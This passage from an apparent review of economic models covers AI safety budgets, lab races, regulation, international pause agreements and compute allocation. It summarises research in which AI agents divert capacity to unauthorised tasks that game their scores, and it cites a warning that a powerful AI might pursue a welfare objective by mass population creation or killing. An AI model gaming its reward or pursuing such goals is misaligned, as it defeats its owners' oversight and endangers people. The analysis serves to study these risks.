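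These figures still contain the mismatch of units in Jones's equation. With matching units, 6.1 becomes 0.61, so the first dollar of safety buys only 61 cents' worth of protection on average and the best single budget is zero. The average of the separate budgets would still be about half a percent of GDP, because some cases justify spending. That average can therefore be lower or higher than the best single budget.

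Jones also tries a range of 0 to 10 percent for the initial risk. With matching units, the best single budget is then 6.4 percent of GDP. If the planner knew that the risk was 5 percent and that a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, the best budget would be 8.3 percent. Not knowing how effective the spending is makes the first dollar more valuable, since it might work very well. But it makes later dollars less valuable, because either the early dollars have already removed most of the risk or the spending works so badly that more of it won't achieve much.

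### Planning for the worst case

Averaging requires a probability for every case, and nobody has good ones for AI. Lashkari asks whether the planner should instead be averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In his version, the planner assumes the highest probability of catastrophe that seems possible under each action, then chooses the action with the best worst case.

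Suppose the initial risk could be either 0.1 or 2 percent. Jones's published results imply a budget of zero at 0.1 percent and 23.2 percent of GDP at 2 percent, so a planner who prepares for the worst case would spend 23.2 percent. (With matching units, the same budgets apply to risks of 1 and 20 percent.) A planner who considered the two risks equally likely would spend about 16 percent.

The same attitude has the opposite effect if the planner doubts the remedy. If safety spending might not work, the worst case at every budget is that it doesn't, so the planner should spend nothing, however high the risk is. A planner who is unsure about both the risk and the remedy also spends nothing, because they assume that the danger is great and that spending won't reduce it.

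Preparing for the worst is a poor way to treat a small doubt about whether the spending works. At a 5 percent risk, with matching units, a 10 percent chance that the spending is useless lowers the best budget from 8.3 to 7.2 percent of GDP if the planner averages over the possibilities, and to zero if the planner prepares for the worst. Ambiguity aversion therefore supports a larger budget only if the planner is confident that the money would do some good.

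### Learning while time passes

A government can also revise its choice as it learns. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one that may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries that have switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become.

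Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. Suppose the technology initially has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster has a hazard rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to 8.4 percent, and after twenty it falls to 3.3 percent. The planner lets an industry switch to the technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The least dangerous industries switch first, and adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

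Faster growth can make it best to adopt a technology more slowly. If a disaster causes damage that starts at $1 a year and grows forever, a planner who discounts at 5 percent values that damage at $33 when it grows by 2 percent a year and at $100 when it grows by 4 percent. The technology's benefits grow too, but a short delay gives up only a small part of them, while a disaster makes the damage permanent. In the first years, the added benefits of faster growth can still outweigh the added damage, so the result holds only after some date.

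The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model has no safety budget and can be cautious only by giving up output. If money could also limit the damage, the case for spending it would weaken as the perceived risk fell and strengthen as the technology grew. In the example above, the perceived risk falls by about 8 percent a year at first, so expected damage falls only if the technology grows more slowly than that. AI could easily grow faster, in which case several years without a disaster would be no reason to cut the budget.

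The model also assumes that the disaster, if it is coming at all, is equally likely to appear in any year. This fits a flaw that is present from the start but fits AI takeover badly, because a year without a disaster when AI systems are weak is little evidence about much stronger systems.

### Learning by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm can be discovered only through use. His planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, wider use in the first period makes the planner more likely to find out before the second.

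The next table applies his assumptions to an invented case. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harm would cause a loss of 4, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 35% | 100% | None |
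| 45% | None | None |

(Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints somewhat different formulas, which contain algebra slips. The table uses the expected payoffs from which he starts.)

Without learning, the planner should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If adoption is reversible, learning raises that limit to 39 percent, because a bad first period reveals the problem and the planner can then stop. If adoption is irreversible, the planner has a reason to go slowly, but some use is still worthwhile when the chance of harm is slightly above 25 percent.

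Gans's argument favours spending a safety budget on measures that detect harm in use and make it possible to withdraw a system, such as incident reporting and working alternatives to AI. These should be ready before wide adoption. He is mainly concerned with harms like misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, which people can learn from. No one could learn from an extinction, so his argument applies to extreme risks only if smaller failures give warning of them, and some extreme risks might come without such warning.

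### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad, and it can't reverse what it has done. The company learns which it is both by scaling up and as time passes, and it may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take the risk than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

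In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology given only what it knows, and caps the company at that pace. The cap changes as the regulator learns more, and the company may go slower. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including a tax, guarantees society a better result in the worst case over everything the company might know or want.

The proof relies on the company being more willing to take risks than society is. If such a company still chooses to slow down, it must have learned something that would make society want to slow down too. The regulator can therefore leave the decision to slow down to the company and only needs to stop it from going too fast.

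With a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is also the only such policy that the regulator would never want to replace later. This matters for AI because a threat to stop development has little effect if everyone expects the government to give in.

The regulator plans for the worst case about what the company knows and wants, but still assigns ordinary probabilities to whether the technology is dangerous. This use of the worst case therefore doesn't lead to the paralysis described above.

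Koh and Sanguanmoo briefly extend the model to safety work. A bad technology can turn good over time, for instance if safety research succeeds, and this is no easier at larger scales. Slowing down then provides protection as well as information. But the rate of success doesn't depend on how much anyone spends, so the model gives a reason to slow down but doesn't determine how large the safety budget should be. They also leave open where the limit should be and who should enforce it.

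### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator might want to promise the public that the monthly hazard from AI will stay below a ceiling, and promise industry that no advance will be delayed by more than a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a regulator can make both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. It uses Gan's model of a lab, with a hazard ceiling of about 5 percent a month and a 30-month deadline for a job that takes 18 months at full speed.

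Without any safety knowledge, the finished model would have a state risk 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the productivity that Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's example, a lab that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months per halving, or 17.2 months in all. If research were only 57 percent as productive, the same work would take the full 30 months, and at any lower productivity no plan could meet the risk ceiling within that time.

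Gan then constructs a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. The lab devotes all its compute to safety research for 12 months. Its stock of chips quadruples in that time, so it can repeat the full-speed development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for safety. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value, nobody knows whether any plan works.

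That leaves little room for error. If the 12-month pause used to fit productivity left a 50 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 40 percent, productivity would be about 70 percent of the fitted value, which is barely enough for the plan. The plan also depends on early knowledge staying useful as models improve. If half of that knowledge lost its value, the plan would require more than twice the minimum productivity instead of 1.21 times.

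Customers would receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least the fitted value, the lab needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research, and customers lose 4.1 percent. Early spending on measuring how much safety research reduces risk could therefore pay for itself, even if it made no model safer directly.

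A regulator who can't rule out low productivity has to accept uncertainty about either the delay or the risk. If the regulator fixes a ceiling on risk, the delay depends on productivity. Gan's simulated rule adds 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. If the regulator fixes the shares of compute instead, the dates are certain but the risk depends on productivity.

A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed, so the ceiling offers less protection than it seems to. Under Gan's plan, the chance is 8 percent at the lowest productivity for which the plan works, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. A limit on the total hazard over the whole period would protect the public more directly.

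### Fixing compute shares in advance

Gan also studies a regulator who must set the shares of compute before learning how safety research works. The regulator uses a rule called minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option for the situation that arises, and the regulator picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Minimax regret avoids the extreme advice that comes from planning for the worst case. Suppose a country faces a 5 percent risk, and its spending either works as in Jones's baseline or does nothing. Spending nothing causes large regret if the money would have worked, and spending 8.3 percent of GDP causes large regret if it wouldn't. A budget of about 2.2 percent of GDP minimizes the largest regret. The planner doesn't need to assign probabilities to the cases, but the answer depends on which cases the planner lists, and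 an implausible case counts as much as a likely one.

Gan's regulator considers 13 versions of safety research. They differ in how productive it is, whether the knowledge carries over to stronger models, whether larger experiments yield more knowledge, whether safety work also advances capability, and whether the danger continues after the lab finishes. The regulator chooses constant shares that satisfy the limits on lost services and delay in every version.

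In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, a regulator who must choose the shares without knowing the version does almost as well as one who knows it. The chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher with the 11.5 percent service budget, and at most 0.28 points higher with larger budgets. What customers lose under a given set of shares doesn't depend on how well safety research works, so the regulator knows in advance which shares fit the budget. The best of these shares are also nearly the same in all ten versions.

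If safety work advances capability and customers can use all the compute that a finished lab releases, the largest regret rises to 5.9 points, because the fixed shares leave part of the service budget unspent. Learning whether safety work advances capability would eliminate this regret, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

The small regrets also partly reflect how few options Gan compares. The informed regulator must also use constant shares, even though a safety share that starts high and then falls does better in the baseline. All the versions make the same assumptions about when the danger arises and how customers value services.

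Shares with low regret can still carry a high risk. If the danger continues in full after the lab finishes, catastrophe is almost certain under the chosen shares. Their regret is low in that case only because every other set of constant shares within the regulator's budget does about as badly.

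## Models with several labs and governments

Most of the models so far assume that one planner pays for everything, labs and taxpayers follow the rules, and no rival reacts. Without these assumptions, the allocation that is best for everyone may be one that no lab or government would choose for itself. A country that pays for safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, and a lab that slows down may lose its market to one that doesn't.

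### Who would pay for safety

Chevalier points out that Jones does not say who would do the spending he recommends. He seems to mean that each government would spend on behalf of its own citizens. But his benchmarks come from risks where the people who act or pay get most of the protection. People who stayed at home during the pandemic reduced their own risk more than anyone else's, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction also protects everyone who paid nothing. The amount Americans pay to save some American lives is therefore a poor guide to what they would pay to save everyone. Other countries may leave the spending to them, much as most countries leave asteroid defence to the United States and Europe.

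Jones's equation can show how much this matters. Suppose his country becomes *n* identical countries that have the same people and income in total, and each counts only its own citizens. A dollar of safety removes as much risk as before, but the country that spends it counts only one *n*th of the lives it protects. If every country spends the same share x of its GDP on safety, the best share for each satisfies

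e^(6.93x) = (4.23/n)(1 − x)²

| Number of countries | Safety share of GDP | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 0.88% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.98% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00% |

With five countries, the first dollar spent on safety is worth $4.23 to all of them together but only 85 cents to the country that spends it.

Jones's mismatch of units still inflates these figures. When the units match and the risk is 5 percent, a single planner spends 8.3 percent of GDP, two countries spend 0.6 percent each, and three countries spend nothing.

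The loss is smaller if adding countries also adds money. With two countries the size of the one in Jones's model, each would spend 9.0 percent of GDP under his original equation, compared with 13.3 percent under a joint planner.

An agreement can solve the problem if each country's spending depends on everyone else's. If each of five countries spends a dollar only when the other four do, its dollar buys five dollars' worth of safety, and all five choose the share a single planner would. Each country would still do better by staying out of the agreement while the others paid.

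A country that free rides on safety research at least does no harm. Chevalier worries more about a country reducing risk by restraining its own AI development, because other countries, especially poorer ones that need the income more, may respond by taking more risk. That response would undo some of the benefit, and it is closer to a race than to free riding.

### Simple models of a race

Economists had studied patent races for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) credits *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be safe. In 2023, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager modeled racing developers who buy compute and split it between safety and performance, to study compute prices and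 safety subsidies.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models firms that each choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. According to Gan, the main result is that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

As an invented example, suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on speed, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe equals the fraction of the firms' combined budget that goes to safety. Two firms with equal budgets then put half of the combined budget into speed, three put in two-thirds, and four put in three-quarters. A firm that moves a dollar from safety to speed gets all of the improvement in its own chance of winning, but its rivals bear part of the added risk of catastrophe. A firm with no rivals would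 put almost everything into safety.

The firms in this kind of model choose only once, so it leaves out how they react to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models those reactions. Two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time, and both face the same hazard of disaster. In Gan's summary, the firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and pacing is harder to sustain when they can hide their capabilities. A firm can hardly respond to a rival speeding up if it can't see the change. But the threshold rises on its own, so the firms can't make themselves safer by spending more on safety research.

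### Why racing labs go too fast

In Gan's own model of a race, three labs each have the same technology as the lab in the single-lab model. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute to use for capability research. It uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business of a given value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of both rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

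V is the amount by which total hazard falls if all three labs finish one month later. If only one lab slows down, total hazard falls by a third of V. That lab loses 0.25 percent of its value from waiting longer and another 2.5 percent from worse odds of winning. It therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.3 percent. If the three labs decided together, one of them would win the prize at any pace, so they would accept the delay whenever V was at least 0.25 percent.

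For N labs, the value of V at which a racing lab stops speeding up is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Racing labs move too fast because they are competing for the prize and because each counts only part of the danger it adds. Gan removes each cause separately and both together.

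| Situation | Capability research share of compute | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing is riskier than a common rule because the labs are in a contest and because they don't count all the danger they add. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk. If the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65 percent. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the three figures are 69, 20 and 44 percent. The two causes reinforce each other, so there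 is no single correct way to calculate how much of the gap is due to each.

Gan does not measure the value of a head start, but sets it so that racing labs choose to put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. This assumes that the labs know the true risk. If lab leaders instead think the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 10 percent, V is 0.63 percent at a 50 percent research share. Even without a race, labs would then want to go faster than that, because they stop speeding up only where V reaches 0.75 percent. Optimism about the risk could therefore explain fast development as well as rivalry does. Even these optimistic labs would gain from a common rule, though, because 0.63 percent is still above 0.25 percent.

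In the model, the risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, each puts in 95 percent and the chance is 81 percent. Customers then get no compute, which can happen only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' goals. No real lab could pay for its chips without serving customers.

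### Pledges, common rules and openness

Restraint by one lab lowers the chance of catastrophe far less than a common rule does. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. A voluntary pledge by all three to keep to 0.06 percent wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by raising its share again.

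A common rule that takes 69 months is hard to imagine in practice. If the rule may delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent. These rules are best for the labs, not for society. They leave out what customers lose by waiting, but also the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry.

Openness is a more surprising remedy. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being required to, because no lab could get ahead and research by any lab would move all of them closer to the danger. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Each of these gives labs a reason to race again or adds a new competitor.

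### Too much AI capacity without a race

Firms can also use too much AI when they aren't racing each other. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models many small firms whose owners hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that improves its score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. A loss that hits every firm becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

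When agents divert capacity, firms have less use for workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable. The agents' objectives include profit as well as their scores, so they then divert less. The danger of a common loss weakens this effect, because the loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

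An owner who installs more capacity ignores the effect on everyone else. The added capacity raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and gives agents at other firms less reason to do it. The extra diversion raises the chance of a common loss, which encourages still more diversion. Under Pinter's conditions, a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off.

The result can reverse when the economy has two sectors. In one of Pinter's examples, device makers install more AI capacity. Software becomes scarce relative to devices, so its price rises. The agents in software firms then shift towards useful work, and total diversion falls. A small charge on capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other, so the case for a single tax on all AI capacity is weaker than the one-sector model suggests.

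In Pinter's model, owners can also pay to check what their agents do. If every firm checks more, wages rise and cancel part of the benefit, so extra spending on checks doesn't always help. Moving money from AI capacity to checks can help, because it reduces diversion without giving up useful production.

The sizes of all these effects are unknown. Pinter asked language models for plausible values, and their central estimates imply little diversion for now. Language models' estimates are weak evidence, especially on whether AI systems do what people intend.

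### Taxes, subsidies and minimum shares

Jones ends his spending paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should pay for safety research. The tax would raise money for research that countries and companies underfund. It would be a blunt way to slow a race, because safety research and serving customers use the same chips as capability research. A tax that raises every lab's costs equally also does not remove the prize for finishing first.

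A charge on speed itself would be better targeted, but it would have to be large. With the numbers in Gan's race model, keeping three labs to the 69-month pace would take a charge of about 2.7 percent of a lab's expected value for each month it finished early. A lab that finished in month 18 would lose about three-quarters of its value. Gan also cites a 2023 paper by Guerreiro and colleagues that shows taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo prefer a direct limit on speed, partly because it does not depend on what each developer believes.

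Safety subsidies reduce risk, but labs can offset part of the reduction by developing faster. Suppose a subsidy persuades all three labs to raise their safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent. If they kept their research share at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. In Gan's race model, they raise it to 75 percent because development is now safer, and the chance falls only to 54 percent. Labs respond in a similar way if safety research becomes more productive instead, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

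A minimum safety share alone has the same weakness. The AI Futures Project's plan avoids it by also setting a minimum share for customers, which limits what is left for capability research. This plan is the only one of these remedies that directly stops labs from using safety gains to go faster, and it requires the most from inspectors.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered the government the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company commits to

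- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, although its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable.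 The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race because it contains no limit on speed and no penalties, so each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before. The audits could still reduce risk if they led labs to do more safety work. But even if every lab devoted 25 percent of its compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent, compared with about 4 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

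The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from Gan's modelling assumption that the accord changes safety effort but does not affect research. In practice, an audit could slow a company down if the auditor found a problem that took months to fix and the company held back its next model until then. The accord commits companies to fix problems, but it doesn't oblige them to stop work in the meantime.

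Audits might also help labs slow down together, since Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder. But labs would need to see each other's audit results, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them.

### Rules at home and a rival abroad

A rule for American labs does not bind labs elsewhere. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and keeps racing. This country would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but this source disappears as the gap closes. A leader whose labs followed the 0.06 percent rule would fall behind after about 14 months. To stay ahead until it finished, the leader would need to put at least 0.85 percent of its compute into capability research.

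Some domestic rules can backfire. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's labs from 75 to 65 percent if there is no follower. If a follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the world's chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late, when its models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to reach the same stage. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period. With 25 percent for safety and 5 percent for capability research, the world's chance of catastrophe falls to 41 percent.

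These figures apply if the danger ends in both countries as soon as one of them finishes its programme. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own, the chance is 99 percent in a race and still 86 percent with minimum shares.

### Agreements between countries

If both countries pause capability research but continue safety research, neither falls behind. In Gan's model, a 24-month joint pause lowers the world's chance of catastrophe to 7 percent, or to 79 percent if the follower stays dangerous until it finishes. The leader couldn't pause that long alone, because the follower would overtake it after 12 months.

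Each country still has an incentive to cheat. In Gan's model, which uses invented values, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore gives no advantage once the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

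Inspectors have to detect a secret programme before the cheating country catches up. Both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs on more compute and catches up faster. Inspectors then have less time to detect it, which makes inspections cost more.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
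|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so from month 18.9 the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The agreement therefore lasts much less time than the five-year pause in Plan A, another AI Futures Project proposal, under which the United States and China would stop from 2035 to 2040. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. Requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader extends it to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. An agreement that also stopped chip stocks from growing would remove the cause of the problem, if inspectors could find all the chips.

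Similar rivals have less time before the follower catches up. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader, and relies only on its own research catches up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, no agreement with that follower can start.

The date of 18.9 months depends on the invented values. When Gan uses the model's own risks instead, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race and 2.3 percent after a 36-month joint pause. With a race that dangerous, a leader that caught the follower cheating would prefer to keep waiting, since restarting would probably end in disaster for both. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth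 so little that the agreement ends almost immediately.

The benefit of cheating is also unclear. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Cheating makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use its stronger models before the leader catches up. A government that feared this would want more than the minimum level of monitoring, under which a cheat has a 68 percent chance of success.

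## Dividing compute among people, and the place of basic needs

Very few formal models cover how to divide compute among a population. Most of those come from computer science and cover how the users of one system should share its chips.

### Rules for sharing chips

In *Computable Fairness*, Park and Kim (2026) score each user's contribution, such as how much their computer improves a jointly trained model. A user with score z gets a share of compute proportional to e^(βz), where β sets how much the score matters. Two users who score 2 and 1 get equal shares at β = 0, a 73–27 split at β = 1 and a 95–5 split at β = 3. The operator chooses β by weighing the loss from giving high scorers too little against the loss from concentrating compute among a few users.

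If the operator weighs the two losses equally, the formulas give the highest scorer 2.7 times as much compute as the lowest. The ratio is the same whether the scores are 1 and 1.01 or 1 and 100, because the efficiency loss rescales every set of scores to run from 0 to 1. A larger problem with applying the formulas to a whole society is that they allocate compute by contribution, regardless of need.

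*QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) limits inequality directly. Its planner maximises the value of the data that users supply to a network, but has to keep the Gini coefficient of their rewards below a cap. (The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one person gets everything.)

*Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) is about how much compute AI providers spend on each query. In one simulated market for answers to maths problems, a small model generated 16 attempts per question, more than was worthwhile. An auction, with the same model serving everyone, raised welfare entirely by cutting the excess attempts. Sharing compute well therefore partly means not wasting it on people who already have access.

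### Equal people and unequal needs

A planner who cares about needs can start from a simple utility formula. Let person i need m units of compute before any more does them good, and let their utility be log(c − m), where c is what they get. One more unit is then worth 1/(c − m) to them. At the best allocation this value is the same for everyone, so everyone has the same amount above their own need:

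cᵢ = mᵢ + (total compute − total needs) / number of people

The planner gives everyone the same share if they all have the same needs. If two people need 4 and 0 units and 12 are available, the planner covers the need of 4 and divides the other 8 equally, so they get 8 and 4. An equal split would leave the first person with 2 units above their need and the second with 6. The 8–4 split has a Gini coefficient of 0.17, so a cap of 0.1 would forbid it. A limit on inequality can therefore disadvantage people with greater needs.

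With only 3 units, the formula has no answer, because the first person's need can't be met and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. The planner needs a separate rationing rule, and the right one depends on what a partial allocation can do. If the first person needs 4 units to finish a calculation and 3 are useless, all 3 should go to the second person. If each unit relieves some of the first person's hardship, there is a good case for giving all 3 to the first person.

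A lottery would give both people a chance, but a welfare function that counts only outcomes assigns no value to the fairness of the draw. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when AI tools should ask users for clarification, uses such a function.

Hospitals face the same problem when they run short of ventilators. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), the planner gives extra weight to the worst-off patients when overall welfare is high, and less as a crisis deepens. This is nearly the opposite of a basic-needs floor, which matters most when supplies are short.

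### Total, average and worst-off

Growiec and Prettner put the main welfare functions into one formula:

N^ν × u( [Σ cᵢ^μ]^(1/μ) )

N is the number of people, and ν sets how much adding people raises welfare. The parameter μ sets how much the planner dislikes inequality. At μ = 1 only total consumption matters, and as μ falls towards minus infinity only the worst-off person matters. Growiec and Prettner get total welfare with μ = 1 and ν = 1, average welfare with μ = 1 and ν = 0, and the welfare of the worst-off person with a very low μ and ν = 0.

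The formula is flawed because it adds the terms in the bracket instead of averaging them. As a result, doubling the population at the same consumption per head raises welfare in the supposed average case and lowers it at μ = −1. Averaging the terms removes both effects. The next table uses the averaged formula for 12 units split between two people, and shows the equal consumption per person that would be just as good as each split.

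| μ | 6 and 6 | 8 and 4 | 11 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| −1 | 6 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Minus infinity | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Growiec and Prettner's calculations leave out inequality, which is equivalent to setting μ = 1. Their curvature θ then applies only to society as a whole, so it makes no difference whether a dollar today goes to a rich or a poor person. A planner who instead adds up each person's utility at θ = 2 ranks these splits as in the row for μ = −1.

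These functions include needs only if the modeller adds them. A planner who cares about the worst-off person's consumption splits the 12 units equally, even if one person needs 4 of them. If consumption counts only above each person's need, the same planner gives that person 8 units and the other person 4.

For a fixed population, maximising total utility and maximising average utility always lead to the same allocation. They differ if the planner also chooses the population size. Suppose there are 12 units to share, a person with c units has utility log(c), and subsistence is c = 1. Total utility is highest with four people who have 3 units each, while average utility is highest with one person who has all 12. Growiec and Prettner warn that a very powerful AI might pursue total utility by creating a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, or pursue average utility by keeping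 numbers down through birth control or even killing.

### When owning compute matters

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, asks whether owning compute affects who gets the things that AI can't make cheaper. In Song's model, people buy a good made by AI, a good in fixed supply, such as well-placed land, and everything else. They pay with their income and with the rent from whatever they own. If everyone puts the same weights β on the fixed good and γ on everything else, then

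spending on the fixed good = (β/γ) × (total resources − spending on the AI-made good)

If AI halves the price of the good it makes and people buy less than twice as much of it, they have money left over and bid up the price of land. If they buy more than twice as much, land gets cheaper. In the simplest version, where everyone is alike, the dividing line between these cases is a curvature of 1 in the utility of the AI-made good.

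A person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the fixed asset. Owning compute adds to purchasing power only if compute earns rent, and Song describes two cases. If people want a limited amount of the AI-made good and better technology gets more from each chip, the rent shrinks towards zero. If output has a hard limit and demand always reaches it, the rent persists. In Song's simulation, owning ten more percentage points of compute eventually adds about three points to a person's share of the fixed good when the rent persists, and almost nothing when it shrinks.

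Dividing a single asset equally can make access less equal. If one person has 80 percent of purchasing power and 20 percent of the land, another has the reverse, and β equals γ, each gets half the use of the land. If a reform then splits the land equally, their shares of its use become 65 and 35 percent. But that starting point is unusual. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the people who own the most capital to own the most AI as well, in which case spreading ownership of either more widely would reduce inequality.

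Song also assumes competitive markets. A company that controlled most of the world's compute could keep prices above cost or refuse to serve some people, so it would have more power than the rent it earned would give it.

### Universal basic capital, income and compute

Growiec and colleagues argue that once AI can do every essential task without people, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital, including chips and robots. They compare ways to share it.

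| Proposal | What each person gets | Long-run effect in their model |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | A claim on capital income that they can't sell | Less inequality of ownership and income |
| Tax on capital or compute | Equal cash payments | Less inequality of income only |
| Permits to build compute and robots | Equal payments from the sale of permits | Less inequality of income only |
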